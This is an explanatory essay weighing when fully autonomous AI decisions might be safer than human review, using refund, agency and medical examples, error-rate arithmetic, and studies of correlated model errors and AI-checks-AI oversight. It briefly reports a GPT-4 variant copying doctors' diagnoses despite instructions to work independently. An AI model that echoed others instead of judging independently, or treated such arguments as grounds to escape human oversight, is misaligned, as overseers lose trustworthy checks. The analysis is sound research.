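# When fully autonomous AI decisions could be safer than human decisions

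## The claim and its terms

A fully autonomous decision takes effect without anyone approving it first or watching to stop it. Software has made simple decisions of this kind for decades. For example, a bank's computer declines a card payment in a second or two, and no employee sees the transaction. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, has widened the range of decisions people could hand over to include driving a car, reading a medical scan and estimating whether a defendant will return to court. The usual response to the risk of error is to keep a person in the process, but some writers hold that in certain conditions the person makes the outcome worse.

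Their claim, in full, is that an AI system should decide alone when four conditions hold:

- it errs less often than the people it replaces;
- it logs its decisions, so that an investigator can later reconstruct what information went in, what came out and when;
- it gives an explanation that the affected person or an auditor can check;
- its decisions are reversible, meaning that people can undo most of the harm of a wrong decision once they discover it.

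Logs, explanations and reversal are ways to handle the errors an AI still makes, even if it makes fewer than humans do. All three are used after a decision has taken effect, so their value depends on the detection lag, the time between the start of a fault and its discovery.

Versions of the claim exist for driving and combat. Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You* (undated) argues that people and robots should not take turns driving. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* (also undated). He argues that a last-minute human override is least reliable in combat, where the stakes are highest, because time is short and the operator has no more information than the system. Santoro still wants people to set the system's limits beforehand and monitor it for signs of general breakdown, but he rejects overriding single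 decisions as the main safeguard.

Other papers call for much the same safeguards, but not as a replacement for people. *Can AI autonomously build, operate, and use the entire data stack?* (2025) calls for audit trails and tamper-evident logs in fully autonomous agents, along with rules on when an agent must ask for human help and a way to shut it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability, legibility and interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents, with human oversight as a separate principle.

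Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, offering 12 arguments for it and rebutting 6 counterarguments. The disagreement is partly over the term "fully autonomous", which they reserve for the highest of three levels, an AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. A program that approves refunds by itself under a rule its owner wrote makes fully autonomous decisions in the sense used here, but would not reach their top level.

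### Degrees of human involvement

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a £40 pair of headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop has the order history, a photograph and an AI system that estimates whether the complaint is genuine.

With a human in the loop, the system recommends a refund, but a clerk must approve it before the money goes out, so no refunds go out when the clerk is off sick.

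With a human on the loop, the system orders each refund, and the money leaves the shop's account half an hour later unless a supervisor watching a screen of pending refunds cancels it. If the supervisor is off sick, every refund goes out.

With the human out of the loop, the system pays each refund immediately and nobody watches. An accountant may examine a sample of refunds at the end of the month and recover some money or have the system corrected. The decision is still fully autonomous because the accountant could not have stopped the payment.

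These arrangements differ in what the machine does by default. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) ask designers whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction first. They complain that the phrase "human in the loop" usually leaves this open. One typical definition requires only human input "at some level", which they call practically meaningless. They also separate two meanings of "loop". A person whom colleagues keep in the loop receives information but isn't expected to act. In a control loop, a signal goes back and changes what the machine does. A clerk who gets a copy of every refund notice is in the loop only in the first sense.

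*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For the refund, the prediction is a 97% probability that the complaint is genuine, the recommendation is to pay, the decision commits the shop to paying, and the execution is the bank transfer. A manager who set the rule "pay automatically above 90%" has shaped every later refund but approved none of them, so it would be misleading to say that the shop has a human in the loop.

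Even a clerk with an approve button may have little effect. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is mostly a formality unless the reviewer can see the relevant evidence, has enough time to weigh it, has the authority to step in and can change what happens. A clerk who handles 600 complaints in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, without breaks. If the screen shows only the recommendation and not the photograph, the clerk also lacks evidence, and if managers question every refusal, the clerk may also lack authority. The rate of overrides, in which a person replaces the system's decision with a different one, doesn't show whether the review is real, because two overrides in a thousand could mean either that the system is nearly always right or that the clerk has stopped looking.

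Under staged autonomy, a shop reduces human review step by step as the system builds a track record, perhaps starting with refunds below £20. The objection in Nautilus is to a different gradual path, in which driver-assistance software steers for a while and hands control back when the situation becomes difficult, which is the worst moment for a person to take over. The objection is much weaker for refunds, because a clerk who receives the doubtful ones can take an hour over them.

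### What the International AI Safety Report says about human review

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. More than 100 experts guided the work. According to the report, designing systems to work with people is important where a wrong decision can do significant harm, as in finance, healthcare and policing, but keeping a human in the loop is often impractical. Sometimes decisions come too fast, as in a chat application with millions of users. In other cases, human bias and error can amplify the risk because errors compound. People who review AI output also tend to show automation bias, accepting the output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

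Of these observations, only the one about compounding errors implies that removing the person could reduce harm, and the passage gives no figure for how often errors compound. If review is impractical, a shop or hospital cannot have it at the speed or volume it wants, but the unreviewed system may still be too dangerous to use. Automation bias makes a reviewer less useful, perhaps almost useless, but a reviewer who catches one error in fifty and does no harm elsewhere still makes the system slightly safer.

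The report also doesn't offer strong evidence in favor of human reviewers. Bengio and colleagues include human-in-the-loop design among the measures that could keep critical functions running when an AI system fails, but they found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work for AI.

The volume of decisions will make this question pressing whatever the evidence on safety. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) assumes that experts, whether people or more capable AI systems, cannot feasibly review every decision an agent makes at scale, so someone has to choose which ones to check.

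### Error rate and risk

An error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by the number of decisions. Risk, in the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that the shop receives 10,000 complaints a month (the figures are invented):

| | Error rate | Wrong decisions | Average loss per error | Total loss |
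|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 3% | 300 | £20 | £6,000 |
| AI system | 1% | 100 | £90 | £9,000 |

The system makes a third as many mistakes as the clerks, but its mistakes cost 50% more in total. This could easily happen if the clerks slow down and ask a colleague about a £900 laptop, while the system applies the same threshold to it as to a £9 cable.

A single error rate also combines different kinds of mistakes. The shop can pay a dishonest customer or refuse an honest one, and a stricter threshold means fewer payments to dishonest customers but more refusals of honest ones. Santoro describes the same trade-off for weapons, between missing a real threat and attacking people who pose none. He argues that commanders should set the balance in advance because operators under pressure will not strike it consistently, which is a fair argument for a written rule. Because of this trade-off, nobody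 can use error rates to call one system safer than another without first saying how bad each kind of mistake is.

Errors can also cluster. A hundred wrong refund decisions in a month is about three a day, which a complaints desk can handle. The same hundred may arrive in one afternoon if the shop's website starts saving photographs in a new format and the system reads every picture as blank, then refuses every claim that relies on one. A single defect that makes a system wrong in many cases at once is called a common-mode fault. Ten clerks seldom make the same mistake in the same afternoon unless a manager gives them all the same bad instruction. A hundred identical failures are easier to notice than a hundred scattered ones, and a single correction may fix them all, but this advantage disappears when the detection lag is long. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying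 model may fail together, but say that evidence of this in deployed systems is still limited.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes five properties of an action that should limit how far anyone automates it, and the error rate is not among them:

- consequence, the severity of harm if the action is wrong;
- reversibility, whether and how quickly people can undo it, which the paper treats as the most important of the five;
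- time-criticality, how long the decision can wait compared with the time a competent person needs to review it;
- verifiability, whether a check exists that is independent of the model that acts;
- adversarial exposure, whether an opponent can shape the information that the system receives.

Refund decisions are easy to reverse but highly exposed to adversaries. Once the shop pays without review, dishonest customers can try different wordings until one works, so the error rate from last year's complaints no longer applies to this year's.

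The error rate is also hard to know, because removing the reviewer takes away the main source of information on whether the decisions were right. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* points out that feedback on a decision arrives only when someone audits it. If the shop audits 1% of its 10,000 decisions and the true error rate is 1%, it should expect to find one mistake a month. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that, in tasks people can check only by sample, the relation between the information and the correct answer can change while the information looks the same. For example, photographs of broken headphones may look as they did two years ago although more of them are now fakes, and a shop that monitors only the incoming pictures will miss the change.

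### Safer than whom

"Safer than humans" is incomplete without a comparator, which is whatever the AI is measured against. Suppose the system errs in 1% of cases, the average clerk in 3% and the best clerk in 0.5%. The system is then safer than the average clerk but errs twice as often as the best. The claim's wording, "the people it replaces", points to the people who would actually have made the decisions, who are usually closer to the average. That comparison will not reassure a patient or customer who could have had the best person.

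A harder comparison is with a person assisted by the AI. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an agent's accuracy differs from the reliability of the whole system of people and machines, and that evaluators should measure how much safer the system becomes when the agent is added as an extra layer. People get tired and overlook things, so even an imperfect AI that keeps checking can interrupt a chain of errors. If that is right, an AI could outperform the average clerk and still do more good by assisting the clerk than by replacing them. But the AI helps only if people respond sensibly to its warnings, so the paper argues that evaluators should model trust and joint errors explicitly. The pair can also do worse than the AI alone, when the person's overrides introduce more errors than they correct.

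Santoro's argument depends on which human the machine is compared with. To the objection that combat is too novel for a trained model, he replies that a single operator under extreme time pressure would hardly do better. He is comparing the machine with a stressed person who has the same information. He gives no measured error rates for either, and his reply is weaker if the operator has other information or time to wait for it.

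A fair comparison also requires both sides to face the same cases. If the shop sends simple complaints to the system and disputed ones to the clerks, their error rates are weak evidence of which decides better. The result holds only within the operating domain, the range of cases and surroundings in which the developers have tested the system and allow it to decide. Testing a refund system on headphones doesn't show how well it handles prescription glasses. If the realistic alternative to the system is waiting three weeks for a decision, the comparison should also include the harm of the delay.

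### Narrow systems and AI agents

So far the refund system has only decided whether to pay or refuse. It is a narrow system, like software that screens scans for one disease. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that pursues a goal by taking many actions with software tools. An agent told to "resolve customer complaints" might pay the refund, offer a voucher, change the delivery address, write to the supplier or close the account. The agent, rather than the shop, chooses which action to take in each case.

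This makes the claim harder to test. An auditor can count the narrow system's wrong decisions and compare them with those of clerks handling the same complaints, but it is unclear whether to count an agent's errors by action or by completed task. If each action has a 1% chance of error, and errors are independent, about 18% of twenty-step tasks contain at least one error. The harm from one step may also depend on the next, as when the agent misidentifies a customer, then issues a wrong refund and closes an account.

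*The Ineliminable Anchor* places long, open-ended tasks in a separate tier because errors spread from one step to the next, and some consequences are irreversible or come too fast for a person to respond. It recommends checkpoints during the task, checks before serious irreversible actions, and automatic safeguards where people are too slow. Bengio and colleagues note that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts directly. In February 2026, they judged that no combination of methods ensured the reliability that critical domains require.

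Human review also changes when the AI is general-purpose. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that a person can oversee a narrow tool by checking whether its output makes sense in a wider context they know, without checking its inner workings. General-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself, so to check it properly, an officer would have to spend the time and expertise that the tool was meant to save. Officers therefore get the promised productivity only to the extent that they relax their oversight, and the paper calls the usual promise of both productivity and oversight incoherent. That seems too strong where checking an answer is much quicker than producing it, as with a refund amount that must match a receipt, but it fits an intelligence summary that nobody can verify without reading the files.

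Whether a system is narrow depends partly on its permissions. An agent that can only pay refunds below £50, to the card used for the purchase, is close to a narrow system whatever model it uses. If the same agent can also access customer accounts and the supplier's mailbox, a record of accurate refunds no longer covers most of what it can do.

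## A simple model of when removing the human reduces harm

A refund system that can only pay or refuse is simple enough to model with arithmetic. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, and overriding a right answer always produces a wrong one. A reviewer's effect on the number of errors therefore depends on three quantities:

- a, the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong;
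- c, the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects;
- w, the share of the AI's right decisions that the reviewer spoils.

### What a reviewer adds and removes

After review, two kinds of error remain: those the reviewer missed, a(1 − c), and those the reviewer introduced, (1 − a)w. The error rate with review is the sum of the two, and without review it is simply a. Review lowers the error rate only if it removes more errors than it adds, so ac must be larger than (1 − a)w. Rearranged, the condition is:

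a > w / (c + w)

Suppose a clerk corrects half of the system's errors and spoils 2% of its right decisions. The threshold is 0.02 / 0.52, or 3.85%. If the system errs in 2% of 10,000 complaints, the clerk corrects 100 of the 200 errors but spoils 196 of the 9,800 right decisions, which raises the error rate to 2.96%. If the system errs in 10% of them, the same clerk corrects 500 errors and spoils 180 right decisions, which lowers the rate to 6.8%. The results differ because a more accurate system leaves the clerk fewer errors to correct and more right decisions to spoil.

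Researchers can measure c and w. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so their rates correspond to 1 − c and w. Some experiments record the person's own answer before showing the AI's. For these, the scoring scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which exactly one of the two was initially right. This is useful for studying trust, but it excludes cases in which both began with the same mistake, so using its figures in the formula will probably overstate c. Researchers have found that overrides improve decisions in some settings and worsen them in others.

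*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes, for simplicity, that reviewers are always correct and so never spoil a right decision. With c at 100% and w at zero, the threshold is also zero, so review can never make decisions less accurate and the only argument against it is its cost. The model therefore can't be used to test whether removing the human could be safer.

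The formula also treats c as fixed, but reviewers adjust their effort. In the queueing model of *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer spends time on a draft only if its risk of error exceeds a threshold, which rises as other work queues up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up lines of a company's accounts. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines (27 minutes) was worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%. The reviewer checked more when the stated error rate was higher. The experiment covered one AI model and no people, but a busy clerk has the same incentive to check less when errors seem rare.

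If this holds for people, c falls as the AI improves. Suppose the clerk now corrects only 10% of errors and still changes 2% of right decisions to wrong ones. The threshold rises to 16.7% while the AI's error rate falls. If the clerk approves everything, c and w are both zero, and review adds wage costs without changing any decisions.

### When some errors cost more

The formula counts every error equally. Weighting the errors that review removes and the errors it adds by their average harm accounts for severity. For example, software that clears medical scans might err only by missing tumours, and its human reviewer only by ordering unnecessary recalls. If a missed tumour does ten times as much harm as a recall, the AI error rate above which review helps falls from 3.85% to 0.4%. At an AI error rate of 2%, review still increases the number of errors by almost half, but it prevents about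 five times as much harm as it causes. If the reviewer's errors were instead ten times as harmful as the software's, review would help only above an AI error rate of 28.6%.

Review also takes time and money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads figures from documents. A person should check a figure when the probability that it is right is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the error rate after review, k is the cost of checking and L is the loss from an error. Suppose checking costs £1 and 2% of checked figures are still wrong. If a mistake would cost £20, a person should check any figure with less than a 93% chance of being right. For a £1,000 mistake the cut-off is 97.9%, and for a £1 mistake checking is never worthwhile. A single confidence threshold would therefore be wrong for most figures.

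An organization can have a clerk review only some decisions. Suppose the system that makes 200 errors in 10,000 complaints marks 1,000 complaints as doubtful, and these contain 120 of the errors. If the clerk reviews only these, they correct 60 errors and make about 18 right decisions wrong. The total falls to 158 errors, compared with 200 without review and 296 with review of every complaint. The gain depends on errors being more common among the complaints the system marks. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* warns that a stricter confidence threshold need not reduce the risk unless confidence is related to loss.

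### One fault, thousands of errors

In the model so far, the AI errs at a steady rate. Now suppose a public agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and its staff get 3% of them, or 3,000, wrong. An AI system gets 1% wrong in an ordinary year, but in one year in twenty a common-mode fault makes 40% of its decisions wrong. These figures are invented, though governments and trading firms have had faults of this kind.

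If nobody finds the fault all year, the AI makes 40,000 errors. Its average is then 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 40,000, or 2,950 errors a year, almost the same as the staff's 3,000. Over twenty years the staff would make about 60,000 errors and the AI about 59,000, but 40,000 of the AI's errors would fall in a single year. An evaluation in any of the other nineteen years would show the AI making a third as many errors as the staff.

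If the agency finds and repairs the fault within a week, about 770 decisions go wrong during that week, and the AI's average falls to about 1,040 errors a year. Finding and repairing the fault this quickly prevents about 1,900 errors a year on average, while halving the AI's ordinary error rate to 0.5% would prevent only 475.

Logs help shorten the detection lag only if someone reads them. For a fault this large, a small sample is enough. An auditor who checks 20 logged decisions a week, roughly 1% of the agency's total, would normally find one error every five weeks, but about eight a week during the fault. The same sample is much worse for detecting a slow decline, because even if the error rate rose from 1% to 3%, the auditor would still find less than one error a week on average. Explanations can also help. If a refusal letter gives the reason as "no photograph attached", an applicant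 who attached one can report the fault on the first day.

After the agency discovers a fault, it also needs the logs to identify the affected decisions and reverse them. The table shows the average number of uncorrected errors per year, depending on how soon the agency finds the fault and whether it reverses the errors made before then.

| Agency finds the fault after | Reverses none of the errors | Reverses 80% of the errors |
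|---|---|---|
| One year | 2,950 | 1,350 |
| One month | 1,160 | 1,030 |
| One week | 1,040 | 1,010 |

Being able to reverse decisions is most valuable when errors are detected slowly, but it is also hardest then because more errors build up. A team that can re-examine 100 decisions a day needs eight days for 770 errors and 400 working days for 40,000. Some harm also becomes permanent in the meantime. For example, a family that lost its flat does not get it back when it is paid a year's missing rent support.

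In this example, a human reviewer is less effective than the audit. If the clerk from the first calculation reviews every decision and nobody recognizes the fault, the average is about 3,420 errors a year, which is worse than either the staff or the unreviewed AI. The clerk halves the errors in the bad year but adds almost 1,500 in each ordinary year. If the clerk notices the fault within a week, the average falls to about 2,500, still more than twice that of the AI with a weekly audit. A lower w or more severe faults could reverse the result.

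### What a record without failures proves

Nobody knows in advance that a fault will occur one year in twenty. A developer may have only a test with no serious failures, from which the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If each case independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After n cases without a failure, 3/n is therefore an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For example, the bound is 1% after 300 cases without failure and 0.01% after 30,000.

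*Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule is common in drug safety, where a trial may be too small to reveal a rare side effect. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that using it to assign frequencies to side effects that no trial observed can make them look more common than they are. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and raises the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For an AI system, a million decisions without a complaint are weak evidence of safety if the people affected could not tell when a decision was wrong.

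The rule also requires independent cases, and common-mode faults violate this. After a year without such a fault, the agency has records of 100,000 decisions but only one observation about a fault that occurs once in twenty years. It would need about sixty fault-free years to conclude with 95% confidence that such faults occur in no more than 5% of years. If they do occur in 5% of years, there is a 60% chance of seeing none in ten years. Testers can shorten the wait by causing faults on purpose, for instance by feeding the system blank photographs, but only for faults they have thought of.

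### When everyone uses the same algorithm

If several organizations rely on one system, a single fault can affect all of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even without a fault. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own human ranking or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

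The algorithm is always the better choice for whichever firm hires first. If the second firm uses the same list, it can only take the next name. In many standard models of ranking error, it would find a better candidate on average by using its own independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions of this kind, some algorithms are accurate enough that both firms will adopt them, even though the two hires together are worse than if both firms had used people.

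This happens only when the algorithm's advantage is modest, because a nearly perfect list is best for everyone. The loss can be small. With three candidates and one common assumption about errors, it was about 4%, and in an example with three firms, each firm's result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. In one well-known ranking model, sharing has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analysed a different hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The mechanism depends on competition for the same candidates, so it has little bearing on refunds or medical scans, where one correct decision does not prevent another.

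### Errors shared between language models

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying from different suppliers may give less protection against shared faults than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models using a different measure. Both papers relied on tests with fixed answers, which may not represent longer work.

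Researchers often express this overlap as an effective number of votes. If n models have an average correlation ρ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Nine independent models with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong on the same item, but these nine were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors had been independent.

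Kohli chose many items because people disagree about them, so some of the "errors" are disputable. Human annotators were not fully independent either, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same measure. Errors by the agency's staff would also overlap, though probably less. In a different kind of task, *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models that answer questions about images had fewer than three effective votes.

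The most recent figures, which cover stronger models, come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, chose the better of two answers. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Suppose a company runs two such models, each wrong in 8% of cases, and sends a case to a person only when they disagree. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong in 0.64% of cases, but at a correlation of 0.56 both are wrong in about 4.8%. A person would then see about 40% of the cases the first model gets wrong, instead of 92%.

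Adding weaker models to the three strong ones made the group more independent but lowered the accuracy of its majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%. Greater independence therefore helps only if the added models are also accurate enough.

### When one model reviews another

A company that removes its human reviewers may want an AI reviewer instead. The same formula applies, with c and w now describing the second model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions. Models gained least from checking their own work and most from being checked by a model from a different family. The benefit was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical problems.

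*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. When asked to check their own answers, the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones, which makes c about 29%. They were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even though nobody told them whose it was. Jin and colleagues then added a second check that asked about one specific visual detail. Among the answers the models had accepted, it rejected 23.9% of the wrong ones and 12.1% of the right ones.

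By the formula, this check helps only if more than about a third of the accepted answers are wrong. More than half were wrong here, so the check helped. If a hospital's software were wrong 20% of the time, the same check would remove 48 errors per 1,000 answers and add 97.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. When the model that wrote the material and a different model each reviewed it once, they found 56.7% of the errors between them. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. This result only weakly supports using a different model. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit could come from a better reviewer. Song also had to exclude some records of doubtful origin.

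### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that conditions stay the same. If the agency's applicants change, the AI's error rate could rise by half a percentage point a year and reach the staff's 3% after four years, without any sudden failure. The reviewer's figures could change too. A clerk who adds little in routine cases may be the only one to notice that a new law has made the old decisions wrong. In that case c would be highest when it matters most, and an average from ordinary years would not reflect this.

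It also assumes that errors happen by chance, which is no longer true once dishonest applicants look for wordings that work. Clerks differ in what they find suspicious, so a false story that works on one may fail with the next. An AI system with fixed rules may accept the same story every time, and one successful applicant can publish the wording. The rule of three does not apply here because these attempts are not independent.

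Finally, the model counts total errors, not how they are distributed among applicants. Suppose that 800 of the AI's 1,000 errors fall on 5,000 applicants whose names the software reads badly. Their error rate is 16%, more than five times their rate with the staff, although the system as a whole is three times as accurate. The same people may also be rejected by every employer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those were surely poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected, so the 20% is not a count of errors. But a qualified applicant whom the models misjudge has fewer other employers to try.

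## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Researchers can give the same task to people, to an AI system and to people who see the system's answer. They can then measure whether the people who see the answer correct more errors than they add. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments of this kind published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

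### The meta-analysis

The experiments used different tasks and scoring systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common measure, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation is roughly how far scores typically lie from the average. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

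On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07, 370 effect sizes) but better than people alone (g = +0.64). The comparison with people alone is relevant to a hospital that has to keep its doctors in charge and is deciding whether to buy the software. A hospital that is considering removing the doctors needs a comparison with the AI alone, and that result depended on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with. Adding a person reduced accuracy when the AI was better (g = −0.54), while the combination outperformed both when the person was better (g = +0.46).

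One research team found that adding a person to an AI increased errors in one task and reduced them in another. Both tasks used the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In the first, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's prediction, so adding a person raised the AI's errors from 270 per 1,000 reviews to 310. In the second, participants identified birds in photographs. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so adding a person cut the AI's errors from 270 per 1,000 photographs to 100.

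Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. The figures fit this explanation. Participants judging hotel reviews were right 69% of the time, the same as someone who took the AI's answer for a random 78% of the reviews and their own for the rest, so the result is no evidence that they could tell when the AI was wrong. In the bird task, choosing at random between the AI's answers and their own would have given participants an accuracy between 73% and 81%. They reached 90%, so they must have had some idea of which answers to trust.

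The average is a poor guide to any single system, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. It may also exaggerate the losses, since part of the better performer's lead in a small experiment is probably luck. That luck cannot explain the gains in experiments where people outperformed AI.

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could be due to chance. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence about a shop that sends only doubtful complaints to a clerk. The losses came from tasks with a fixed set of options, where g averaged −0.27. For tasks such as writing or making images, the average was +0.19, which is not clearly different from zero.

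The AI systems in these experiments are now at least three years old, and most came before the language models that doctors consult today.

### Doctors with and without a language model

In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use conventional reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4, a language model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and marking scheme with 70 other doctors. They customized GPT-4 so that it and the doctor each assessed the case, and it then set out where they agreed and disagreed. One group of doctors saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, while the other group gave theirs first.

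In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a single group of 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer and sources from a system built on Llama 4 and could change their own answer.

| | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% |
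| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 87% | 82% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

The doctors' scores in the first row come from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the AI's from Everett and colleagues. Scores in both trials include marks for reasoning as well as for the diagnosis, so a score of 75% does not mean that a quarter of the diagnoses were wrong. The figures in the last row are shares of correct answers, and the one for the AI alone is calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues published.

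The AI alone scored highest each time, but its lead over the assisted doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues could have been due to chance. Everett and colleagues explained in an earlier version of the paper that the AI's score was based on only 30 answers. Seeing the AI's opinion raised the doctor's score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

Comparing the two trials suggests that the way doctors work with a model affects how much they gain from it. The AI alone did about equally well in both, but doctors' scores rose by 2 points with ordinary access and by 7 to 10 with the customized version. However, the customized version's second opinions partly reflected the doctors' own. Although it was instructed to analyse each case independently, it repeated all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when it had seen them, compared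 with 3% when it had not.

The dermatology study is detailed enough to treat the doctors as reviewers of the AI. Of 736 answers, the doctors got 215 wrong alone and 128 wrong with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 92 wrong. The doctors' final answers corrected 34% of the AI's errors and replaced 10% of its right answers with wrong ones. At those rates, review lowers the AI's error rate only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time, and here it was wrong 12.5% of the time.

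However, the questions came from public collections, so the AI may have seen some of them in training. On new, open-ended cases, Llama 4 with the same search system was right only 62% of the time. If the doctors corrected wrong answers and changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rates on these cases, their review would reduce errors.

Other medical studies also give mixed results. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled trials and found that doctors with AI did not always outperform the AI alone, though they called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a later trial of treatment decisions rather than diagnosis found that GPT-4 improved doctors' scores but made them slower. Companies have since replaced the models in all these trials. If newer models have a larger lead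 over doctors, the pattern in the meta-analysis suggests that adding a doctor would reduce accuracy more, but these trials did not test that.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Some researchers measure automation bias by planting wrong advice and counting how often people follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

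*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis was wrong in 23.9% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the other doctors. If the deliberate errors affected only the diagnoses in those three cases, the error rate there was about 38%.

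Both experiments compared wrong advice with right advice. Measuring the harm done by wrong advice also requires knowing how often people would make the same mistake with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

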